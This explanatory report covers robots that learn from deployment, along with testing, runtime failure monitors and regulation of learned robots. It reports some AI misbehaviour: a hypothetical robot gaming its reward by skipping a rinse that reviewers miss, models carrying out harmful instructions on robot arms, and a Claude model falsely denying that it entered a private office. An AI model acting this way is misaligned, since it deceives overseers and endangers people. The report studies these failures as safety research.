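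RECAP starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, and the robot then attempts that task hundreds of times. During some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot goes wrong, which provides corrections like those in DAgger. People then use set criteria to label each attempt a success or a failure.

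An attempt can last 15 minutes, so one label at the end shows little about which movements helped. A robot may grip the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle and have trouble only later, when fitting it into the machine. To find the original mistake, the team trains a second model, called the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The robot loses one point for every step and gets a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. When success is likely, the estimate $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left.

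The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $N$ is the number of steps between the two estimates. Suppose the value function predicts that an espresso needs 5,000 more steps, or 100 seconds at 50 steps a second. The robot spends 50 steps gripping the portafilter. If the grip is good and the estimate falls to 4,900, the advantage is −50 − 4,900 + 5,000 = 50. If the grip is crooked and the estimate rises to 5,020, the advantage is −70.

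For each action, software adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Corrections by the expert always get the positive label. The team then retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad. When the robot is deployed, its prompt always specifies a positive advantage, much as π0.7's prompt always specifies quality 5.

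Suppose a policy grips from the left 60% of the time and from the right 40%, and that 20% of the left grips and 70% of the right grips are labeled positive. Right grips then make up 0.28 ÷ (0.12 + 0.28) = 70% of the positive examples, so the retrained policy will use the right grip about 70% of the time. It will not learn a third grip that nobody has tried. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration naive because the robot finds new solutions only through random variation or when a person takes over.

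### What practice improved

Learning from its own experience more than doubled the robot's throughput (successful attempts per hour) and roughly halved its failure rate on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. The final policies succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at every task except the varied laundry. One ran continuously for 13 hours making espresso drinks. The company had earlier announced that the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours, and neither account explains the difference.

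Practice can also fix a specific fault. Amin and colleagues laid out T-shirts in a position from which the policy often folded them badly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without operator corrections, it folded them properly 97% of the time.

These results are fairly narrow. The team tested each policy in the same setting where it had practised, and fine-tuned a separate policy for each task, so practice at making espresso did not improve the laundry policy. People also had to label the attempts and reset the scene. Each round of training took about 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

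Retraining the whole model is too slow for a robot to improve from one attempt to the next. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a faster method for short, delicate steps such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a one-degree tilt moves the tip 1.7 millimetres, more than half the width of the 3-millimetre screw.

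The method leaves the large model unchanged during practice. That model compresses what it has computed about the scene into a short summary, which a small network on the robot uses to adjust the large model's proposed movements. A second small network estimates which adjustments are worth making. Both are small enough to update hundreds of times a second. Training also penalises the first network for large changes to the original proposal, so the movements the robot tries stay fairly close to what it already does.

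A robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster from 15 minutes of practice data, which took two hours to collect, including resets. Its median attempt went from 228 steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person controlling the robot. Half of the final attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset, so a supervisor could not have learned from reviewing the demonstrations how fast the trained robot would move.

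Robots that learn on the job are also reaching factories. In November 2026 the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) presented AIR, a wheeled humanoid that starts each new job under the control of a remote or nearby operator. The company records every run and trains its model until AIR can do the job alone, typically within a month. The operator stays available for situations that are new to the robot.

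### NEO at home

The main household example is NEO, a humanoid from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) opened advance orders at $20,000, with a $499 monthly subscription to follow. They promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, and that its abilities would grow with every software update.

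1X's product page for its robot, *NEO*, describes autonomous work as the default. For a chore that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely. The session completes the chore and produces training data. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, puts recordings of operators stepping in after a failure at the top of the company's "data pyramid", above video of people doing chores.

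According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, the Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who can connect only at a time the owner has set, and only after the owner lets them in with a voice command or a phone. The Expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the Expert can also hear through the robot. The light rings in place of NEO's ears change colour while an Expert is connected.

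1X promises to blur people in the Expert's view, though not the rest of the room. It also lets owners mark areas that NEO must not enter, such as a bedroom, but NEO then can't clean those areas.

Børnich has described data sharing as part of a social contract with buyers. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* quotes him as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." But in FAQ answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that owners can always opt out and that it does not sell their data or build profiles of them. SMARTmania reports that NEO still works for people who opt out. It sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, but 1X says the servers should not store it.

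Early buyers had few of these promises in their contracts. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required anyone paying the $200 deposit to accept the company's privacy policy. The *Privacy Policy* (2025) covered the website, payments and marketing, but did not mention recordings from the robot's cameras or microphones. Customers would see the full terms of sale only when 1X invited them to complete the purchase. They would then have 14 days to read the terms and could still get the deposit back during that time.

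### What NEO has shown it can do

Independent evidence about NEO's abilities is limited and already old. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that when *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot in October 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, and an operator controlled it from another room. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Notebookcheck notes that the robot tested was a predecessor of the model planned for 2026, so the test may underrate the product customers receive.

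1X showed some autonomous work in its launch video. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes Børnich as saying that every action labelled as AI in the video was fully autonomous. The labelled scenes included opening a door and putting away dishes. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) doubted that such demonstrations were close to useful housework. He had yet to see any humanoid do the laundry from start to finish, including emptying the pockets and putting the clothes away.

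In January 2026 1X released a world model that turns a request into a short generated video and then into movements. The company says this lets its robot NEO attempt tasks it has never seen. SMARTmania reports that the model struggled with pouring and needed 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement.

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced in April that the first robots from the company's California factory would go mainly to employees, who would test them at home, and that customer deliveries would start later in the year. As of early December, there appears to have been no independent test of a production NEO in a customer's home.

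In the closest comparison from late 2026, Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of attempts at household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News reports the result in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole job. A household robot at that level would need frequent help. In a podcast interview covered by Xataka, Børnich said remote control will never disappear entirely, partly because people will want to use it. When he travels, he attends meetings at 1X through a NEO.

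### When an update changes every robot

Figure used one fixed version of its policy for each task across all 30 homes. Its 56% result applies to those versions and may not hold for a version trained on new data a month later.

RECAP's results show that an update can make a robot worse. Each round of training on the box-assembly task added 600 attempts by the policy alone and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell after the first round and then roughly doubled in the second. Success rates rose in both, so a team that checked only success would have missed the drop.

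Amin and colleagues also start every round from the original pretrained model, because repeatedly retraining the latest version could make it drift. A new policy therefore has the old one's abilities only if it learns them again from the training data. Suppose a robot completes 900 of 1,000 test chores, and an update fixes 40 failures but breaks 15 chores that used to work. The score rises to 925, but an owner who needs several of those 15 chores done has a worse robot. Developers therefore need to test old abilities as well as new ones after each update.

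How far a mistake can spread depends on what the update changes and how the developer distributes it.

| System | New training data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Hundreds of labelled attempts per round | The whole policy for one task |
| Physical Intelligence's faster method | As little as 15 minutes of attempts | Small networks that adjust one skill |
| NEO | Data from homes, including sessions with Experts | A base model that many robots use |
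| AIR | Recorded runs under an operator's control | A skill that other AIR robots can use |

1X's factories are meant to reach a capacity of 10,000 NEOs a year. Suppose 10,000 robots each do five chores a day, and an update introduces a dangerous mistake that happens once in 10,000 chores. The fleet would make the mistake about five times a day, but a single robot would make it only about once in five and a half years, so its owner might never see it.

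A company can limit the damage by sending an update to a few robots first. But it would have to observe about 30,000 chores to have a 95% chance of seeing this mistake at least once. A trial group of 100 robots would need 60 days to do that many. If the company issued a new version every month, it would release the next update before the trial of the last one had finished.

Physical Intelligence says its faster method could eventually run during deployment. If each robot learned separately, one mistake would not spread to the whole fleet, but each of ten thousand robots might have a slightly different policy, and testing one would reveal less about the others. Because the large model stays fixed, engineers could at least restore a robot's original behaviour by deleting the small networks.

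### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Corrections depend on somebody seeing that the robot has gone wrong. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that an operator has to recognise the right moment to take over and then make a good correction. RECAP labels every correction as positive, even a clumsy one. Amin and colleagues chose this rule even though they accept that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task.

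Letting the robot practise alone reduces its dependence on operators, but people still decide which attempts succeeded. If they miss a fault, training can make it more common. Suppose a cup-washing robot loses one point per step and 1,000 points for a failed attempt, and its final rinse takes 150 steps. Skipping the rinse saves 150 points every time and loses 1,000 only when a reviewer notices the soap left on the cup. If reviewers catch fewer than 15% of the soapy cups, skipping the rinse raises the robot's average score.

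This problem is likely to be worse in homes than in a laboratory. NEO's chore feature lets owners schedule work and come back to a tidier home, so often nobody will be watching. Owners will also book Experts mainly for chores they know NEO cannot do. The company may therefore collect many corrections for difficult new chores and few for unnoticed mistakes in familiar ones, such as putting a damp wooden board away in a closed cupboard. Asking people to inspect a random sample of supposedly successful chores would find some of these mistakes, but it would also reduce owners' privacy somewhat.

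### Whether a person or a policy is in control

Someone watching a robot often can't tell whether a person is controlling it. On 28 October 2026 the website Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site could not check the last. None indicated when a person was in control. Ten videos are too few to judge an industry, and an unlabelled video may still show real autonomy.

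The same confusion has arisen at live events. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests in October 2024, people were remotely controlling part of what they did. SMARTmania notes that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. A guest might reasonably have concluded that the robots could already do all of this on their own.

In a home, whether a person is operating the robot also affects privacy. Someone may not mind undressing in front of a machine but would mind if a stranger were looking through its cameras. NEO's coloured ear rings are a useful signal because visitors can see them on the robot itself, although visitors still have to know what the colour means. Owners can also control NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so a babysitter or cleaner would need to know when their employer was controlling the robot.

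After an accident, investigators would need to know whether a person or the policy was controlling the robot at each moment. Developers that use a method like RECAP should be able to tell them, because the training software has to label human corrections separately from the policy's own actions. Showing the same information on the robot and in the owner's app would add little cost.

### The case that deployment makes robots safer

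Developers argue that robots need deployment data to become reliable. Physical Intelligence says demonstrations can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time, because small errors grow. Recordings of deployed robots show what happens after those errors. 1X says it uses data from homes to improve both the safety and the abilities of its NEO robot.

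Rare faults also appear sooner in large fleets. For the mistake that occurs once in 10,000 chores, a laboratory with ten robots doing five chores a day would need 600 days to complete the 30,000 chores. A fleet of 10,000 robots working at the same rate would complete them in less than a day, and the developer could then send a correction to every robot. This is a safety advantage if somebody notices and reports the mistake, but customers would be the first to encounter it.

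Remote operators can also make the early period safer. Embodied AI keeps an operator available after AIR has learned a job, and Token Runner cites the head of Zeroth, another robot company, who thinks remote control in homes will be necessary for safety. An operator can prevent an accident only if they are already watching or the robot asks for help in time, so a scheduled Expert session does not protect anyone during the rest of the week.

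The published results support the developers' claims about reliability better than their claims about safety. Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, and most of the failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, so halving those failures does not halve accidents. RECAP's reward also favours speed, so harm affects training only if it makes an attempt fail or slows it down. A robot that knocks over a vase while folding a shirt could still receive a success label. Counts of collisions, breakages and emergency stops per hour of work, before and after each update, would be much better evidence of whether learning from deployment makes robots safer.

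## Testing learned robots and monitoring them as they act, 2022 to 2026

A robot that washes ten cups without breaking any could still break one in four over the long run. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of failing, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual test rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, and the borderline rate solves

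$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With $n = 10$, this gives $p \approx 0.26$, so ten attempts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. For large $n$, $p$ is close to $3/n$, so a robot must handle about 3,000 cups without a breakage to show that it breaks fewer than one in 1,000. At four minutes a cup, including resetting the scene, that takes 200 hours. If one cup breaks, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

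In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as the existing traffic.

These calculations assume that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. A clean record of washing 3,000 cups in one kitchen is weak evidence about how the robot will do in a kitchen with a deeper sink. Updating the policy also weakens the evidence, because the old policy produced it. Confirming a small improvement takes many attempts too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 90% to 95%, a team needs about 430 attempts with each version.

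In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot in two Mercedes-Benz factories. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. The news reports don't give the number of attempts, so it is unclear how precise the 96% figure is. A score of 48 out of 50 would fit a true rate from 86% to over 99%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult to eliminate.

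### Sharing the work between laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing across seven universities that owned the same kind of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene and invents a task, then runs two policies one after the other from the same starting position, without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and chooses the one they prefer.

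A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

This is the taxi drivers' formula with only two routes. It treats all tasks alike, although a task that both policies fail provides almost no evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it to estimate how hard the tasks were and which policies suited them, using only the evaluators' choices.

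To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each of the 612 tasks, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the ranking from all these attempts more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking.

A ranking does not show whether even the top-ranked policy is safe. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently. An evaluator more worried about collisions might have chosen the slower one. The organisers also had a trained person, ready to intervene, test each new policy first, so the most dangerous policies should never have reached the other evaluators.

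### Testing a policy inside generated video

Testing in a simulator avoids the cost of robots and damaged objects. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from Google's video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. The policy outputs a movement, the simulator predicts the resulting images, and the policy uses those to choose its next movement. After eight seconds, a person marks the video as a success or a failure.

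The team compared the results with more than 1,600 attempts by real robots running eight policies. The simulator ranked the policies roughly correctly but underestimated their success rates. Developers can therefore use it to help choose between two versions of a policy, but not to get the failure rate needed for the earlier calculation.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested how well the simulator predicted the effect of unfamiliar scenes. They took the best policy and changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or asked for an object it had not been trained on. The simulator correctly predicted that toys would affect success least and new objects most. To measure ranking errors, the team found, for each condition, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.06, or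 six percentage points. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with so few conditions this could be due to chance.

Its most useful results came from a search for dangerous behaviour. The team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

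A failure found this way is informative even if the simulator is often wrong, because someone can check it on a real robot. A test that finds no failures is much less informative, because the videos last only eight seconds, objects sometimes appear from nowhere, and the generator has trouble with small objects and contact, a problem Dong and colleagues found in other video models. A simulated scene can also be reset after a failure, whereas in a real kitchen broken glass is still on the floor when the next attempt begins. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on embodied AI, points out that resetting the scene does not show that the robot could recover from the failure in the physical world.

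### Tests of common sense about danger

A robot may perform a task reliably even when it should not have started it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether AI models recognise physical danger. The first version appeared in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Two leading models of that period agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time on scenes based on hospital injury reports.

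Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the tests harder with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures. In one written scene, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to name the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and predict how a proposed action would change the risk. The videos test whether a model can find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Each picture comes with a rule about the robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit, and the model has to point only to objects that the rule allows.

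In September 2025 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. The top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. When the danger appeared in video instead of text, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. The models did worst on the rules about the robot's body, which they broke in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on 200 extra examples, one of Google's robotics models had a lower violation rate than any of these, so too little training on such rules was probably part of the problem.

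Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans the steps of a robot's task while a VLA controls its movements. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it beat its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside the model, to test whether such a planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* (2026) calls that test necessary but insufficient, because it does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

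The November release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. Infobae reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 43% when people were nearby. If that is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 35% to 50% or from 65% to 93%, and only 93% would be close to acceptable in a home. DeepMind has also tested how well its models resist attempts to trick a robot into unsafe acts, but the published figures differ. Infobae gives 99.5% for the newest model, while UA.News gives 98.8%. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not link the 99.5% to its new public test.

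### The same models with a robot to control

Nobody has to trick a model for it to do something dangerous. In September 2026 the company Robocurve connected three models to a pair of robot arms and gave them five plainly harmful instructions, 20 times each. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives these results:

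| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 71 | 6 |

The headline's 97% matches only Astra's results. The figure across all three models was 83% (248 of 300 trials). MolmoAct2 caused the least harm only because it was bad at the tasks, and a more skilful version would be more dangerous unless its developers also trained it to refuse.

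Fable refused only when the instruction involved the doll. That instruction was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot show which of these led the model to refuse. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* lists other limits, including that each instruction was worded only one way. Even so, Fable put a can of compressed air on a burner in 16 of 20 trials, which the wording alone seems unlikely to explain.

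*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared what five Claude models say in a written scenario with what they do when controlling a simulated robot in the same situation. In the written scenarios, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling a robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office that it knew or suspected it had entered. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results do not estimate how often such failures would happen in homes. They attribute much of the difference to the models misunderstanding their surroundings. For example, a model controlling a robot has to notice the toddler that the written scenario mentions.

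### What a runtime monitor reads

Developers cannot test a robot in every kitchen, so they also use runtime monitors, which are programs that track a policy while it acts and raise an alarm or stop the robot. Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute and Woven by Toyota, presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful attempts. Engineers train a model to score how far each moment departs from those successes, then use the successes to choose a threshold. While the robot works, the program computes a new score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. For example, if a cup slips sideways in the gripper while the robot is washing it, the scene no longer resembles any successful wash, and the score rises.

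Training only on successes means developers don't have to break things to collect data. The weakness is that something unfamiliar, such as a new tea towel, could raise the score even when the wash is going well. The method may also miss a failure that looks familiar, such as a cup that still has soap on it.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that uses a policy's internal numbers to predict failure. Its developers found that these numbers in a VLA contain information about whether an attempt is succeeding, and that this information carries over from one task to another. They trained a small model on successful and failed attempts to turn the numbers into one score for the likelihood of failure, then tested it on tasks absent from its training. It worked with three policies, including π0. A policy can contain this information without acting on it, as with the probes that could read an instruction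 the robot was ignoring.

Some newer systems instead use a large model to monitor video from the robot's cameras. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can check live video for spills and slips. Hansen and Xu report that it found key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. It did worse at judging a task's progress, placing images in the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

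Whether a second is fast enough depends on the failure. A glass that slips from the gripper at worktop height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a monitor has to react to the bad grip before the glass falls. A robot putting a plate in the wrong cupboard leaves much more time. This is a reason to run a fast monitor and a slow one together. In 2024 Christopher Agia and colleagues combined an image-and-text model that judged progress with a quick check of whether a policy's successive plans agreed with each other. Together, the two monitors detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

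### Setting the alarm

Both *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to limit the rate of false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers record $n$ successful attempts that the monitor was not trained on, note the highest score in each, and sort these from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

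$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful attempts and a 5% target, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose the robot now completes another successful attempt under the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the other 99. Only the top five places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Nobody has to assume anything about the shape of the scores.

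The 5% is an average over many possible sets of 99 attempts. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee also covers only successful attempts, so it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. Engineers have to measure that separately by letting the robot fail.

Suppose a robot fails in 4% of attempts, like the one at Mercedes-Benz, and its monitor catches 80% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch 32 of the 40 failures and raise 48 false alarms. Only 40% of its alarms would be right because failures are rare, just as most of a watch's illness alarms can be wrong because illness is rare. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures and detect others later.

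The guarantee fails in a new home because conditions there differ from those of the 99 attempts. Darker worktops might raise every score, so that a third of good attempts set off the alarm, and after that many false alarms the owner will probably switch the monitor off. It is worse if the new conditions lower the scores, because then the monitor won't sound the alarm even during failures.

An update can cause either problem in a home where the monitor had been working. The risk is greatest for a monitor like the one in *SAFE*, because retraining changes the internal numbers it uses. To restore the guarantee, engineers need new successful attempts with the new policy in the same home. At five chores a day, collecting 99 successes takes about 20 days, so a robot updated every month would have only ten days of properly calibrated monitoring before the next update. The formula still works with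 19 successes, which take four days, but the threshold is then the highest score among them, and the true false-alarm rate has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding about 15%.

### Limits that an update cannot change

Some protections do not depend on the policy. A separate controller can cap the robot's speed, cut its motor force when it pushes against something, and keep its arm inside a fixed space. Evidence that these limits work still holds after the policy is updated, as long as the hardware and the controller stay the same.

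Speed matters because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed. A 30-kilogram robot has 15 joules at one metre per second and less than 4 at half that speed. Engineers can also make a robot stop before a person reaches it. A common formula for the distance at which stopping has to begin is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $T_r$ the time needed to detect the person, $T_s$ the time needed to stop, $B$ the distance the robot covers while braking and $C$ a margin for measurement error. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1. If detection takes 0.1 seconds, stopping takes 0.3 seconds, braking covers 15 centimetres and the margin is 10, the distance is about 1 metre. If detection takes a full second, it grows to 3.3 metres, which is more than many kitchens have.

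This is a good reason not to make emergency stops depend on large models, especially models that run on distant servers, as UA.News says Gemini Robotics 2.5 does. Google's models can halt a humanoid when somebody comes close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It may still be useful in addition to a simple, fast sensor.

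Fixed limits reduce the harm from collisions, but they don't account for what an action means. A robot can hand a knife to a toddler slowly and gently without exceeding any of them. Avoiding most of the dangers in the ASIMOV tests requires a model that recognises what is in front of it.

Stopping is also harder for a robot that has to balance. An arm bolted to a table generally stays still when its power is cut, if it has brakes. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so without power it can fall. If the centre of mass of a 30-kilogram humanoid drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules, roughly 16 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at one metre per second. The robot could fall on a child, and a soft body like NEO's would absorb only some of that energy.

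The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot freezes its arms, sits or kneels down, and then switches off its motors. But this relies on the motors, sensors and balancing software, any of which may have caused the emergency. Designers therefore have to decide which faults should trigger a controlled stop and which should cut the power at once, a choice that is easier for robots on a stable wheeled base.

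### How many robots one person can supervise

Companies often describe a remote operator as the last line of defence. Suppose 50 robots each need help twice an hour, for three minutes each time. They would need 50 × 2 × 3 = 300 minutes of help every hour, enough to keep five operators fully busy. A company with exactly five would soon have a growing queue, because requests arrive irregularly and operators cannot use idle time to handle later requests.

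For 50 robots whose requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1 minute 45 seconds with six people and about 10 seconds with eight, or roughly one person for every six robots. An average wait of 10 seconds is acceptable when a robot has paused in front of a closed door, but too long when it is dropping a glass.

False alarms add to the operators' work. If each of 50 robots attempts 20 short tasks an hour and the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate, the operators get about 50 false alarms an hour, which at a minute each take up most of another person's time. If a bad update doubled the need for help across the fleet at once, ten people would be fully busy, and the company would have to pause some robots or let them wait.

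People watching robots that rarely fail can miss the failures that do occur. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Watching video from several reliable robots is a similar task. Operators probably work best when a monitor alerts them to a specific problem, but then they learn only of the failures the monitor detects.

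### Injuries and near misses

The clearest documented injury involving a learned machine occurred in a self-driving car crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safe, dragging her about 6 metres. Staying still would have been safer. But staying still may be the wrong response for a humanoid losing its balance, so a stopping rule has to suit both the machine and the emergency.

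Cars also provide the best evidence that learned machines can reduce injuries. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo cars with human driving in the same cities and found that the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but they had to compare against a public record of crashes, and the distance is large enough to measure injuries. It is about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess deaths.

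There is much less evidence about humanoids. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The scene in which the robot touched a hand in DeepMind's tests was staged with props.

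The small number of reported injuries from household robots is weak evidence that they are safe, because few of these robots are in homes and their makers do not publish hours of use alongside accident counts. Even 10,000 hours without an injury would rule out only rates above about three injuries per 10,000 hours. A robot that works two hours a day runs for 730 hours a year, so that record would still be compatible with an injury in roughly one home in five every year.

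## Laws and standards for machines that record and learn, 2016 to 2026

Makers of household robots mostly work under laws written for other products, such as security cameras, factory machines and medical devices. Privacy law covers much of what a robot records, and product-safety law covers how it moves. Few rules concern what a model has learned from those recordings. As of December 2026, several of the most relevant laws have not fully taken effect.

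| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt new product-liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| May 2027 | Main duties start under India's data-protection law, on the timetable published in November 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties start for high-risk AI in products, and matching rules for machinery are due |

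The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them a few days before the deadline, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. In that law's preamble, the EU says it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time.

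### Filming people who did not buy the device

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone can film dinner guests for a private album. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, the law firm Noerr relies on this exemption to oppose calls in Germany for a ban on smart glasses.

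The exception does not cover the company behind the device. According to guidance from EU privacy regulators that Europrivacy republished, the makers of smart glasses and linked apps cannot pass their legal duties on to users. The same reasoning should apply to a robot that sends video to its maker. An owner who accepts the company's terms does not waive a visitor's rights.

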